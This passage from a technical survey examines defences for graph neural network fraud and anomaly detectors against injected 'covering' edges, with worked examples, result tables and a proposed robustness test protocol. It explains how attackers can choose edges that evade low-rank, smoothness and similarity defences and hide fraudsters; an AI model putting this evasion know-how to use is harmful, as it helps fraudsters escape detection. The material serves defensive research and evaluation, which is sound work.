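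$$\min_{\mathbf{S},\theta}\; \lVert \mathbf{A}-\mathbf{S}\rVert_F^2 + \alpha\lVert\mathbf{S}\rVert_1 + \beta\lVert\mathbf{S}\rVert_* + \lambda\,\text{tr}(\mathbf{X}^T\mathbf{L}\mathbf{X}) + \gamma L_{\text{GNN}}(\theta,\mathbf{S})$$

The first term keeps the learned graph $\mathbf{S}$ close to the received graph $\mathbf{A}$, and the last is the GNN's ordinary training loss. The sparsity penalty $\lVert\mathbf{S}\rVert_1$ is the sum of all link weights. The low-rank penalty $\lVert\mathbf{S}\rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up the matrix. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. Training alternates between updating the graph and updating the GNN's weights. (Pro-GNN also corrects the smoothness penalty for node degree, which the example above leaves out.)

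A small graph shows why an injected edge raises the rank. Suppose there are two separate groups of four accounts, and every account has an edge to itself and to the rest of its group. The adjacency matrix has two non-zero singular values, 4 and 4, one for each group. Adding a single edge between the groups changes them to 4.30, 3.79, 0.79 and 0.70. If the defender subtracts 0.8 from each singular value and sets negative results to zero, only the two large ones remain. In the rebuilt matrix, the injected edge has a weight of 0.37, while edges within the groups have weights of about 0.8.

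The sparsity penalty does little by itself because it subtracts the same amount from every link's weight. If all links start with equal weights, the attacker's share of a node's links stays the same, as it does with random edge dropout. The sparsity penalty becomes useful once another penalty has given the links different weights. For example, subtracting 0.2 from weights of 0.99 and 0.2 leaves 0.79 and 0.

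### How well Pro-GNN worked on citation networks

Jin, Ma and colleagues tested Pro-GNN against deliberate poisoning, though on node classification rather than anomaly detection. The table shows accuracy after metattack changed 25% of the edges. Polblogs, a network of political blogs, has no node features, so Pro-GNN ran on it without the smoothness penalty.

| Network | GCN, no attack | GCN, attacked | GCN ignoring the graph | Pro-GNN, attacked |
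|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.5% | 47.5% | 62.1% | 69.7% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 56.9% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| PubMed | 87.2% | 75.5% | 84.1% | 86.8% |
| Polblogs | 95.7% | 49.2% | 51.8% | 63.2% |

Pro-GNN beat the attacked GCN by 22 points on Cora, but discarding the graph would have gained 15. Pro-GNN's advantage over discarding the graph was therefore 8 points, which it could get only by recovering useful links. The graph is more useful when the attacker changes fewer edges. With 5% of the edges changed, Pro-GNN reached 82.3% accuracy on Cora and the undefended GCN reached 76.6%.

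When Jin, Ma and colleagues tried one penalty at a time, the low-rank penalty helped most. The smoothness penalty mattered more under heavy attack. Without it, accuracy on Cora at the 25% attack budget was only 56.5%.

Pro-GNN learns link weights for the graph it trains on, which makes it suitable for defending against poisoning. A covering edge added after training has no learned weight, so the defender would have to learn the weights again before scoring.

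### When the anomaly breaks the pattern too

In the two-group example, the low-rank penalty suppressed a link between accounts from otherwise unconnected groups, which is the kind of link a detector of anomalous edges is supposed to flag. The smoothness penalty has the same problem, because neither penalty depends on why a link is unusual. ADEdgeDrop's similarity rule shares this problem.

A smoothness penalty causes a different problem if the defender keeps the graph fixed and applies the penalty to the model's scores. Suppose that without the penalty a fraudster would score 0.9 and a linked honest account 0.1, and that the loss adds the squared changes in both scores to the squared difference between them. The scores that minimise this loss are 0.63 and 0.37. If the fraudster has three such honest neighbours instead of one, its score falls to 0.42, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5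 would miss it even without an attack.

Fraudsters normally have mostly honest neighbours. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this for Amazon reviewers in *Alleviating Structural Distribution Shift in Graph Anomaly Detection*. In the training data, an average of 89% of a fraudulent reviewer's neighbours were honest, compared with 98% of an honest reviewer's. Camouflage links to honest accounts therefore look much like the links a fraudster already has.

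Ordinary GNNs did worse on this data than a model that ignored the graph. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.91 on Amazon and 0.75 on Yelp reviews, while a GCN had 0.87 and 0.57. Models that better handled links between unlike nodes still benefited from the graph, and the best one reached 0.97 and 0.90.

*GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks add links between unlike nodes in homophilic graphs but between like nodes in heterophilic ones. In a heterophilic graph, a smoothness penalty would therefore favour the injected edges over the genuine ones.

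The GJDNet defence doesn't assume either pattern. It projects the features into three separate spaces and, in each one, filters out neighbours whose similarity to the node is far above or below what is typical for that node's neighbourhood. Under an attack on the whole graph, it was more accurate than every method it was compared with on four heterophilic networks. However, these were ordinary classification tasks, and three of the networks had no more than 251 nodes. GJDNet also turns the filter off for nodes with few neighbours, where a handful of injected edges usually does the most harm.

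### Protecting some features from the neighbours

Gao and colleagues designed their method, GDN, for fraud data. Instead of applying one penalty to all features, they divide each node's features into two sets. The class features $\mathbf{C}$ are those with the most influence on the prediction, as measured by its gradient, and the rest are surrounding features $\mathbf{S}$. Two penalties treat the sets differently:

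$$\ell_{\text{class}}(v) = \text{KL}(\mathbf{C}_v, \mathbf{p}_+) - \text{KL}(\mathbf{C}_v, \mathbf{p}_-)$$

$$\ell_{\text{surr}}(v) = \sum_{u \in N(v)}\text{KL}(\mathbf{S}_u,\mathbf{S}_v) - \sum_{u \notin N(v)}\text{KL}(\mathbf{S}_u,\mathbf{S}_v)$$

KL measures the difference between two distributions. For a known anomaly $v$, the first penalty pulls the class features towards a typical anomaly, $\mathbf{p}_+$, and away from a typical normal node, $\mathbf{p}_-$, regardless of its neighbours. The second is a smoothness penalty on only the surrounding features, so normal nodes can still benefit from having similar neighbours. In practice, the sum over non-neighbours uses a random sample of them.

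GDN had an AUC of 0.903 on Yelp, compared with 0.851 for the best rival, PC-GNN. On Amazon the gap was smaller, 0.971 to 0.961. Adding the two penalties to GraphSAGE raised its AUC on Yelp from 0.54 to 0.75, but adding them to a GCN raised its AUC by only 0.01.

These results concern natural change in the graph. Investigators more easily find anomalies that are linked to other anomalies, so the labelled examples can differ from the cases a detector is later applied to. On Amazon, the share of fraudsters' neighbours who were honest rose from 89% in the training data to 96% in the test data. Gao and colleagues also exaggerated the difference by making nodes with many neighbours of their own class more likely to enter the training set. GDN also beat its rivals on that split, which still involved no altered edges.

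An attacker could produce a similar shift. A fraudster with one fraudulent neighbour out of nine is close to the Amazon training average, and 14 new links to honest reviewers would bring the account to the test average. *Revisiting Attack-caused Structural Distribution Shift in Graph Anomaly Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that attacks can both cause and widen the gap between training and test data. In an extended study on four datasets, it attacks the graph to create such a gap and reports that GDN improved both accuracy and robustness. An attack that aims to change the mix of neighbours is a relevant test, but it does not aim to find the links that most disturb GDN's class features. New links can reach those features because GDN still averages over neighbours when it scores a node.

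### Training across different levels of homophily

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalized Graph Anomaly Detection with Homophily-aware Environment Mixup*, use training to find patterns that hold at different levels of homophily. They give a simple formula for why a detector fails when homophily changes. If a linear model predicts whether a node is anomalous from the share of its neighbours that are, the best coefficient is

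$$a^*(h) = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(2h-1)}{h(1-h)/d + \pi(1-\pi)(2h-1)^2}$$

where $h$ is the homophily, $\pi$ the share of anomalies and $d$ the number of neighbours. With 10% anomalies and ten neighbours each, the coefficient is 1.12 at a homophily of 0.8 and −0.65 at 0.4. An anomalous neighbour is evidence of fraud in the first case and evidence against it in the second. The formula assumes that normal and anomalous nodes have the same homophily, which is far from true on Amazon, but it shows how badly a learned rule can transfer.

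Their method, HEM, computes one embedding from the node's own features and another from its neighbourhood, then predicts from how the two relate. A second network lowers the weights of existing links to make the detector's task as hard as possible, and the detector trains on both the original and the reweighted graph. Two further penalties make the reweighted neighbourhoods differ from the originals and keep the average link weight near a set level.

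For the test, Tian and colleagues set aside the 20% of nodes with the lowest homophily. The table shows average precision on these nodes and on ordinary test nodes. HEM processes the neighbourhood with BWGNN, so BWGNN is the natural comparison.

| Data | BWGNN, ordinary | HEM, ordinary | BWGNN, low homophily | GDN, low homophily | HEM, low homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 91.6% | 92.0% | 69.3% | 68.9% | 74.9% |
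| Yelp | 58.2% | 61.4% | 53.0% | 48.4% | 58.5% |
| T-Finance | 93.4% | 94.8% | 62.3% | 59.8% | 66.0% |

On low-homophily nodes, HEM scored 4 to 6 points higher than BWGNN and 1 to 4 points higher than the best rival on each dataset. But most of the loss remained, and HEM still dropped by almost 29 points on T-Finance. GDN did worse than plain BWGNN on all three datasets, which casts doubt on how widely its earlier advantage holds.

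When HEM didn't keep a node's own features separate, its average precision on low-homophily Amazon nodes fell from 74.9% to 66.6%. Keeping them separate might also help against an attack, because added links can't change the embedding of a node's own features.

This experiment again involved only natural variation. The second network can weaken existing links but can't create new ones, so Tian and colleagues never train the detector on a covering edge. The low-homophily nodes' honest neighbours also weren't chosen to lower the score as much as possible, as an attacker's would be.

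### Penalties in a fraud detector under attack

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Fraud Detection from Attacks*, tested structural penalties on fraud data that they had deliberately poisoned. Their detector, GLSGNN, splits the adjacency matrix into three smaller components by singular value decomposition and adjusts all three during training. It keeps every singular value at the start, because discarding the small ones would lose detail. The loss penalises large link weights, big departures from the original graph, and links between nodes with different labels:

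$$L_{\text{class}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}(y_i - y_j)^2$$

This is the smoothness penalty applied to labels instead of features. It assumes that fraudsters are linked mainly to one another, which Wu and colleagues justify by the growth of organised gangs. On Amazon, it penalises most of a fraudster's genuine links. It also gives no direct guidance about unlabelled fraudsters.

The attack changed some features of randomly chosen frauds to values typical of normal cases. In the insurance data, it also replaced the provider on each chosen claim with that of a random normal claim, which changed the claim's links. In the Amazon data, it added false links directly. The table shows AUC without an attack and at the highest attack rate, 25%. RT-GCN is another defence that uses a form of singular value decomposition.

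| Model | Amazon, no attack | Amazon, attacked | Insurance, no attack | Insurance, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.830 | 0.824 | 0.694 | 0.646 |
| Attention network | 0.916 | 0.883 | 0.688 | 0.686 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.571 | 0.619 |
| RT-GCN | 0.976 | 0.966 | 0.534 | 0.535 |
| GLSGNN | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.730 | 0.733 |

GLSGNN's scores hardly changed under attack, but neither did those of most other detectors. The undefended GCN lost only 0.006 on Amazon, so the attack was too weak to show which detectors were robust. Its changes were random rather than designed to fool a model. The results do support GLSGNN's accuracy on the insurance data, where it scored highest even without an attack.

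Pro-GNN scored below the undefended GCN on both datasets, with or without an attack. Poor settings could explain some of the gap, but one would expect a gap anyway because Pro-GNN's penalties were designed for citation networks, where linked papers tend to be alike.

### Edges that satisfy the penalty

An attacker who knows about a penalty can choose edges that it penalises only lightly. In the averaging example, the smoothness penalty raises the number of neighbours at 0.1 that the attacker needs from four to 17, because each counts for only a fifth of a normal link. Less extreme neighbours get higher weights, so the attacker needs only 11 accounts at 0.25. The penalty still makes the attack harder, but a test that used only neighbours at 0.1 would overstate the protection.

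The low-rank penalty can favour a larger attack. In the two-group example, one injected link kept a weight of 0.37. If the same account links to all four members of the other group, each link keeps a weight of 0.78, because the four together resemble ordinary group membership. They also raise the sum of the singular values by less than the single link does (1.35 against 1.58). The sparsity penalty would increase with the extra links, but it increases at the same rate for genuine links.

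Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, exploited this weakness in SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation before training. They favoured edges that matched the main patterns the approximation keeps, and links to nodes with many neighbours worked especially well. Changing 2% of the edges in a citation network cut accuracy below 24%. In Jin, Ma and colleagues' tests, the same defence had kept 78% accuracy on a similar network after metattack changed 5% of the edges.

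Pro-GNN was harder to attack, so Mujkanovic and colleagues had to train several copies from different random starting points and begin their search from a strong attack on an ordinary GCN. They left the low-rank penalty out of the search because it was slow and had no usable gradient, then tested the resulting edges on the complete defence. Pro-GNN, like the other six defences they examined, was less robust than its original tests had suggested.

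## Can injected edges and subgraphs be found and removed?

Defenders can find most injected edges when an attack changes about a tenth of the graph or adds many edges around one node. A few well-chosen edges in a large graph are much harder to remove, because even an accurate test flags far more genuine edges than injected ones. Most of the methods protect node classification. Only two of the main ones, GraphSAC and CVGAD, were evaluated on anomaly detection, and neither was evaluated against an attacker trying to lower an anomaly score.

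### Deleting links between unlike nodes

The simplest method, from *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019), deletes links between nodes that share almost no features. It measures the overlap with the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|F_u \cap F_v|}{|F_u \cup F_v|}$$

$F_u$ is the set of node $u$'s features, so the fraction is the number of features the two nodes share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one paper uses six keywords, another uses five, and they share three, the similarity is 3/8. The defence checks each edge once, before training. In one example, the target node shared at least one feature with each of its genuine neighbours, so all of its links with zero similarity came from the attack.

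Like Pro-GNN, this approach relies on attackers mostly adding edges, usually between dissimilar nodes. *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) describes both tendencies as generally accepted. In fraud graphs, the approach has the same weakness as ADEdgeDrop, because many genuine links also join dissimilar accounts.

A trained model can use more information than feature overlap to find injected edges, but the attack may have distorted its training. *EdgePruner* (2023) uses a model's gradients to choose which edges to remove, and found that injected edges in the training graph interfered with this choice. It therefore also uses feature similarity.

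### When injected edges make one another look normal

Suppose a node has three neighbours, all in class 1, and a test scores each link by the share of the node's other neighbours that are in the same class as the linked neighbour. If an attacker adds one neighbour from class 2, the new link scores 0 and stands out. If the attacker adds three, each injected link scores 2/5, the same as each genuine one. With four, the injected links score 3/6 and the genuine ones only 2/6, so the test ranks the genuine links as more suspicious.

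Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *EDoG*, call this the collective power of malicious edges. Examining a node's whole neighbourhood can reveal malicious edges that tests of single edges miss, because it is unusual for a node's neighbours to be split evenly between two classes when most nodes have neighbours from only one.

EDoG combines both kinds of evidence. A link predictor scores every edge, and EDoG sets aside the least plausible half. It then trains a second model on small subgraphs of what remains, each containing a node and everything within two steps of it. In the tests, more than 90% of the subgraphs contained no injected edges even before this filtering. The model rebuilds each subgraph one edge at a time, in random order, and estimates how likely each edge is to come next. EDoG treats edges with a low average probability as suspicious.

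EDoG adds an outlier test for edges whose two nodes have more than six links in total. The test uses features such as the number of classes among each node's neighbours and how often the two most common classes appear. EDoG then averages the results to get the final score.

The table shows AUC for telling injected edges from genuine ones, averaged over two citation networks and a company's graph of 719 transaction rules. The Katz index scores each edge separately.

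| Attack | Katz index | EDoG |
|---|---|---|
| One added edge | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Several edges added to the target | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Several edges added elsewhere to affect the target | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Metattack, adding up to 5% of all edges | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The joint evidence mattered most for targets with many links. On Cora, when the attacker added edges directly to targets with more than 15 links, the Katz index had an AUC of 0.39, worse than guessing, while EDoG's outlier test had an AUC of 0.91. The samples were small, with at most 20 targets per graph for any attack on a chosen node.

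Xu, Yu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that used only the quarter of possible edges that EDoG had rated least suspicious on the clean graph. The success rate of the one-edge attack on Cora fell from 47.5% to 7.0%. However, this attacker did not search for groups of edges that would make one another look normal.

None of these tests involved an anomaly detector. Even on the transaction rules, the model's task was to recognise which rules were temporary tests.

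### Undoing a poisoning attack one edge at a time

EDoG assumes an attack on a model that is already trained. *FocusedCleaner* (Zhu, Tong and colleagues, 2022) addresses poisoning by reversing the approach of an attack called Metattack. Metattack uses gradients to find the edge change that most increases a GNN's errors, and FocusedCleaner uses them to find the edge whose removal should most reduce those errors.

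Each round has three steps:

1. Train a GNN on the current graph.
2. Pick out likely victims, meaning nodes whose predicted class differs unusually from their neighbours' classes, or nodes with an implausible link.
3. Among edges that touch a likely victim, delete the one with the most promising gradient, measuring errors only on the other nodes.

The second step provides the "focus". Without it, the search would consider every edge, and the victims' unreliable predictions would influence the choice.

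Zhu, Tong and colleagues score a cleaning method by dividing the number of injected edges it removes by the number of edges that were injected, removed or both. When metattack changed 10% of the edges in Cora and FocusedCleaner deleted a similar number, FocusedCleaner scored 55%. If the two numbers were equal, about 71% of its deletions were correct. In one such attack, metattack injected 495 edges, so FocusedCleaner would have removed about 350 of them and about 145 genuine edges. A link predictor used alone scored only 13%, which would make about 23% of its deletions correct.

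Classification accuracy improved a great deal:

| Defence | Cora, 5% changed | Cora, 10% | Cora, 25% | Citeseer, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 61.4% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Similarity pruning | 75.2% | 68.2% | 47.5% | 39.4% |
| FocusedCleaner | 83.6% | 81.1% | 66.0% | 56.1% |

FocusedCleaner did less well on the political blogs graph, which has no node features. When a different attack, MinMax, changed 25% of the graph's edges, FocusedCleaner reached 67.2%, slightly below Pro-GNN's 68.8%.

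FocusedCleaner would be harder to use for fraud detection. It needs labels for part of the graph, and in these tests it had them for a fifth of the nodes. It also finds victim nodes mainly by looking for nodes that differ from their neighbours, as many fraudsters do even when nobody has altered the graph.

### GraphSAC's random samples

GraphSAC finds suspicious nodes rather than edges. Ioannidis, Berberidis and Giannakis (2019), in *GraphSAC*, adapted the idea from RANSAC, the robust fitting method that Zhu and colleagues tried on OddBall. GraphSAC draws a random set of nodes and uses only their labels to predict everyone else's by spreading them along the edges. If more than half of all the predictions match the recorded labels, it accepts the draw. After 50 draws, it averages the accepted predictions:

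$$\hat{\mathbf{P}} = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i\, f(\mathcal{L}_i)}{\sum_i \delta_i}$$

Here $f(\mathcal{L}_i)$ contains the predictions from sample $\mathcal{L}_i$, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if GraphSAC accepts the sample and 0 if not. A node's anomaly score is high when its recorded label disagrees with the average prediction.

A small random sample has a good chance of containing no anomalies. If ten of 1,000 nodes are anomalous, a random set of 50 misses all ten about 60% of the time. If 50 are anomalous, the chance of missing them all falls to about 7%, and the method depends more on rejecting bad samples.

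In one test, Ioannidis and colleagues gave a connected cluster of nodes the same wrong label. Each node in the cluster then agreed with most of its neighbours, so comparing it with them revealed little. GraphSAC can still find it because most of the labels it samples come from outside the cluster. The table shows AUC for this test and for finding ten nodes whose links an attacker had changed. AMEN compares the features of nodes within an egonet.

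| Test | Network | GraphSAC | DOMINANT | AMEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled cluster | Cora | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Mislabelled cluster | Political blogs | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Attacked nodes | Cora | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Attacked nodes | Political blogs | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.89 |

The second test is only partly relevant to hiding fraud, because the attack aimed to make a GCN misclassify the targets, which tends to give them odd neighbours. An attacker who wants a low anomaly score would instead choose edges that make the target look ordinary. GraphSAC samples labels, not edges, so every prediction still uses the injected edges.

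### Removing edges in several rounds

CVGAD, the contrastive detector that Jin, Cao and colleagues built, removes edges as part of anomaly detection. It scores each edge by adding the anomaly scores of its two nodes, then deletes the highest-scoring 1% of edges (1.5% on one dataset). It then resets its weights, trains again and recalculates the scores. After five rounds it has removed about 5% of the edges. Working in rounds helps because the first scores come from a model that trained on all the interfering edges.

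The table shows AUC for different ways of removing edges:

| Edges removed | Cora | Citeseer | Citation | ACM | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.917 | 0.920 | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.955 |
| Least similar features | 0.919 | 0.921 | 0.797 | 0.807 | 0.953 |
| Highest node scores, all at once | 0.919 | 0.925 | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.959 |
| Highest node scores, five rounds | 0.934 | 0.942 | 0.809 | 0.832 | 0.968 |

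CVGAD removes edges in rounds, which raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.026. Removing the least similar links did worse than removing nothing on ACM and PubMed. CVGAD beat seven other detectors on all five datasets, though by only 0.003 on Citeseer.

Jin, Cao and colleagues created the anomalies by linking random nodes into cliques and replacing features, without choosing edges to fool CVGAD. CVGAD would also struggle to detect edges added for cover, because its edge score depends only on the two nodes an edge connects. If a fraudster links to two honest accounts with equal scores, one through a real purchase and the other for cover, both links get the same score.

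### Putting wrongly removed edges back

*Exploiting Self-Refining Normal Graph Structures for Robust Defense against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that an injected edge makes the embeddings of the two nodes it links more similar, so comparing embeddings is less likely to reveal it. Suppose two nodes have values of 0.9 and 0.1, and each has two neighbours with the same value as itself. Averaging each node with its neighbours leaves the two nodes 0.8 apart. If an attacker links them, their averages become 0.7 and 0.3, which halves the difference.

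The defence therefore begins by building a cleaner graph. It computes each node's anomaly score with CoLA, adds the scores of the two nodes on each edge, and deletes the edges with the highest totals. The resulting graph is rough because this step removes many genuine edges along with the injected ones.

Next, it trains an encoder on the rough graph and tries returning random groups of deleted edges. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much a graph and its embeddings reveal about each other. The Graph Pollution Degree is the drop in mutual information when edges return:

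$$\text{GPD} = I\big(G, f(G)\big) - I\big(G', f(G')\big)$$

$G$ is the current clean graph, $G'$ is $G$ with the extra edges added, and $f$ is the encoder. If the drop is below a small threshold, the method keeps the edges. Otherwise it leaves them out, trains the encoder further on $G$ and tries another group.

The table shows classification accuracy after an attack called PGD changed 20% of the edges:

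| Defence | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 54.2% | 42.8% | 80.3% |
| Similarity pruning | 60.5% | 53.6% | 41.5% | 81.5% |
| Deleting edges by CoLA score | 62.5% | 58.8% | 43.3% | 81.6% |
| Full method | 67.0% | 62.3% | 54.7% | 84.1% |

On PubMed, deleting edges by CoLA score gained only half a point over no defence, while the full method gained almost 12. This suggests that recovering genuine edges can matter as much as removing injected ones. Feng and colleagues used an anomaly detector to clean the graph but did not measure whether the cleaned graph helped to find anomalies. They also acknowledge that the method relies on homophily, which fraud graphs often lack.

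### Fifty injected edges among 100,000

In these experiments the attacker often changes a large share of the graph. Cleaning is much less precise when a fraudster adds a few edges as cover to a bank's payment graph, because those edges are a tiny share of the total.

Suppose 50 of 100,000 edges are injected. A test that finds 90% of injected edges and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones would remove 45 injected edges and about 1,000 genuine ones. Lowering the false-positive rate helps, but it has to be very low before most removals are correct:

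| False-positive rate | Injected edges removed | Genuine edges removed | Correct removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 45 | 10 | 82% |

The first test would remove about 446 injected edges and 51 genuine ones from the poisoned Cora graph, where 495 of about 5,550 edges were injected. About 90% of its removals would therefore be correct.

The same change affects F-FADE. When Pal and colleagues replaced 30% of a network's edges, 98% of the detector's flags were correct. If its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same with 50 injected edges in 100,000, only about 5% of its flags would be correct.

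Readers can also miss this problem when results are reported as AUC. EDoG had an AUC of 0.86 against a single added edge. At that AUC, in a graph with 5,429 edges, like Cora, it would rank about 750 genuine edges as more suspicious than the injected one on average.

Newer scoring methods may rank edges better. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trains a model called LEO to tell attack edges from genuine ones, as part of a measure of how noticeable an attack is. LEO had the best average rank among 12 scoring methods for every attack tested. But a defender still needs to know how many genuine edges LEO would flag when injected edges are rare.

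A cleaning test removes the edges that look strangest, and these may include the payments that a fraud team wants to see. Removing 1% of genuine edges this way could therefore harm a detector more than losing 1% at random, which would do little harm.

### Counting suspect edges by account

Grouping flagged edges by account can make the same imperfect test much more useful. Suppose the 100,000 edges connect 10,000 accounts, with about 20 links each, and the 50 injected edges belong to five fraudsters with ten each. An analyst who investigated every account with at least five flagged edges would almost certainly catch all five fraudsters. If false alarms were independent, the chance of any honest account reaching that threshold would be only about 1%.

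In real data, false alarms tend to cluster, because an honest business with unusual customers can have many odd links. Attackers can also spread their edges out. If 25 fraudsters add two edges each and the analyst investigates accounts with two flagged edges, the rule catches about 20 fraudsters along with about 170 honest accounts. In tests on the Los Alamos data, two covering edges were often enough to hide a malicious login, so grouping may help least against some of the attacks that need the fewest edges.

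### Can a detector clean its own input?

An anomaly detector cannot remove covering edges that an attacker chose to get past it. After the attack that Zhao and Hassan tested, a cleaning step that used the detector's own model and threshold would keep all of these edges. A stricter threshold would remove some of them, but also more genuine edges.

A different detector has a better chance of finding injected edges. At the hospital, covering accesses computed against the GNN usually triggered at least one alert from the other detectors Xu and colleagues tried. An attacker who knows about both detectors could look for edges that pass both, though fewer would.

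*Adaptive Multi-Space Defense Framework Against Adversarial Attacks* similarly criticises cleaning methods that rely on a fixed property of normal graphs, because attackers can choose edges that preserve that property. Its method instead builds a second graph from the nodes' features alone and compares embeddings from the two graphs. Injected edges cannot affect the second graph, although the features of fake accounts could.

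Cleaning can also remove the anomalies that the detector is supposed to find. To avoid this, Jin, Cao and colleagues designed CVGAD to train on both the cleaned and the original graph but compute its final scores only on the original. This protects genuine evidence, but any covering edges are still there when the detector scores the target.

### Logging suspect edges instead of deleting them

An analyst can avoid some of this trade-off by keeping suspect edges in the records and scoring each account with and without them. In the earlier averaging example, the fraudulent account scored 0.46 with its four added links and 0.825 without them. A large gap shows that the score depends heavily on the suspect links, so an investigator can check those. If they turn out to be genuine, they are still in the records. A detector that must give a single score could reduce the weight of suspect edges instead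 of removing them.

The suspect edges are also evidence about the accounts they connect. CVGAD counts how often each node touches a removed edge and adds this count to the node's anomaly score. This raised AUC by 0.005 to 0.011 across the five datasets. Zhu, Tong and colleagues point out that finding fake reviews can lead investigators to the accounts behind them, which would not happen with a model that leaves out fake reviews without reporting them.

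Logging edges still takes time because someone has to check them. FocusedCleaner therefore limits how many it flags, but the limit is hard to set. In its tests on Cora, a high enough limit let it find more than 80% of the injected edges, but each increase found fewer new ones, especially when the attack was small. In the example with 100,000 edges, investigators would have to check about 23 flagged edges for each injected one they found.

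## How should a claim of robustness be tested?

A convincing test needs an attacker who knows the defence and tries to defeat it. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tested seven well-known graph defences this way in 2022, robustness was 40% lower on average than under standard attacks. The detector's settings also need care, because a different time window or random seed can change detection rates by tens of percentage points.

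### One attack gives only an upper limit

Let $r(a)$ be the share of targets that a detector still catches under attack $a$. Its robustness at budget $B$ is the lowest share that any permitted attack can reach:

$$R(B) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B)} r(a) \le r(a_0)$$

The set $\mathcal{A}(B)$ contains every attack within the budget, and $a_0$ is the one the researchers ran. If the detector still catches 90% of targets under $a_0$, its true robustness could be anything from 0 to 90%. A stronger attack lowers the upper limit, but raising the lower limit requires a proof, such as the voting certificates.

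Researchers often test a defence with an attack designed for an undefended model. A defence can pass this test just by blocking the kind of edges that attack tends to add. For example, similarity pruning can stop an attack that links only nodes with no features in common, but miss one that links nodes with a few shared features.

### Adaptive attacks on seven defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences and chose seven before running any experiments, usually the most cited of each type. The seven included similarity pruning, SVD-GCN and Pro-GNN, but not adversarial training or certificates. For the standard test, they designed attacks against an ordinary GCN and ran each defence on the altered graphs. For the adaptive test, the attacker knew the defence, its weights and all the data.

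They ran both tests on five random splits of each of two citation networks. At each budget they kept the most damaging attack, which gives a curve of accuracy against budget. For attacks on the whole test set, they measured robustness as the area between this curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores the graph, up to the budget where the two meet. At larger budgets, a defender would do better to ignore the graph.

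Almost half of the defences were less accurate under attack than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as accurate. The researchers had already tuned the defences to be more robust than they were with their published settings, so poor settings don't explain this. GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, kept some advantage on Citeseer but less on Cora ML, so a good result on one network may not carry over to another.

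These were ordinary classification tasks, but the same measure would work for an anomaly detector. The curve would show the share of targets caught at a fixed false-positive rate, and the baseline would be a detector that uses no links.

Designing an adaptive attack takes some work. A first working attack took about half an hour for similarity pruning and three days for SVD-GCN. If part of the defence blocks the gradient, the attacker can replace that part or leave it out of the search, as with Pro-GNN's low-rank penalty. The attacker also needs a suitable objective. An attack that maximises the usual training loss wastes edges on nodes that the model already misclassifies, because their loss keeps rising. An attack that minimises the sum of the targets' anomaly scores, as the one on OddBall does, can similarly waste edges on targets already below the threshold.

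Mujkanovic and colleagues also published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing is little evidence that it is. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a model damaged it more than attacks designed for other models did. SVD-GCN would have partly passed a test on the graphs altered to attack the other defences, although the attack designed for it did severe damage.

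### Defences that rely on one telltale property

In *GPROMPTSHIELD*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a defence should not depend on a hand-picked property, such as low similarity between linked nodes, because an attacker can choose edges that preserve it. Following earlier work, they train several edge detectors on edges produced by simulated attacks.

This makes the defence harder to predict but may not solve the problem. The edge detectors still have to learn some difference between the two kinds of edge, and an attacker with access to the detectors could search for edges they accept.

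GPromptShield adapts a pretrained GNN to a new task by adding learned vectors, called prompts, to the nodes' features. One version gives extra prompts to nodes that appear to have been attacked. The other trains on labels predicted by a model that doesn't use the links. With ten labelled papers per class on Cora ML, the first version's accuracy fell from 78% on the clean graph to 44–48% on four attacked graphs. The second version's fell only from 72% to 66–68%, probably because its training relied less on the links.

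Song and colleagues describe this as a test of GPromptShield against adaptive attacks, but the graphs came from the published collection and were designed to defeat four other defences. An attack designed for GPromptShield might do more damage.

### A test protocol

A fair test of an anomaly detector could follow these steps:

1. Fix the data processing, time window and threshold using only data from before the test period. If the detector refits to each new graph, as OddBall does, fix the rule that sets the threshold.
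2. Measure detection and false alarms without an attack. When comparing two detectors, set their thresholds to give the same number of false alarms.
3. Attack only the malicious items that the detector flagged.
4. State what the attacker knows and may do.
5. Design the attack against the complete system, including any step that removes suspicious edges. Try simpler attacks as well, and keep the most successful one at each budget.
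6. Raise the budget in steps from zero. At each step, report how many targets the attack hides, how many the detector still catches and how many false alarms it raises. If a covering edge triggers an alert, count that attempt as a failure.

The following invented results show why the report needs more than an attack success rate. Two detectors, one plain and one defended, each score 100 malicious connections and 100,000 normal ones. The plain detector faces an attack designed for it. The defended detector faces the same attack, then one designed to defeat its defence.

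| | Plain detector | Defended, same attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, no attack | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Targets caught, no attack | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Caught targets hidden by 2 edges | 16 | 5 | 10 |
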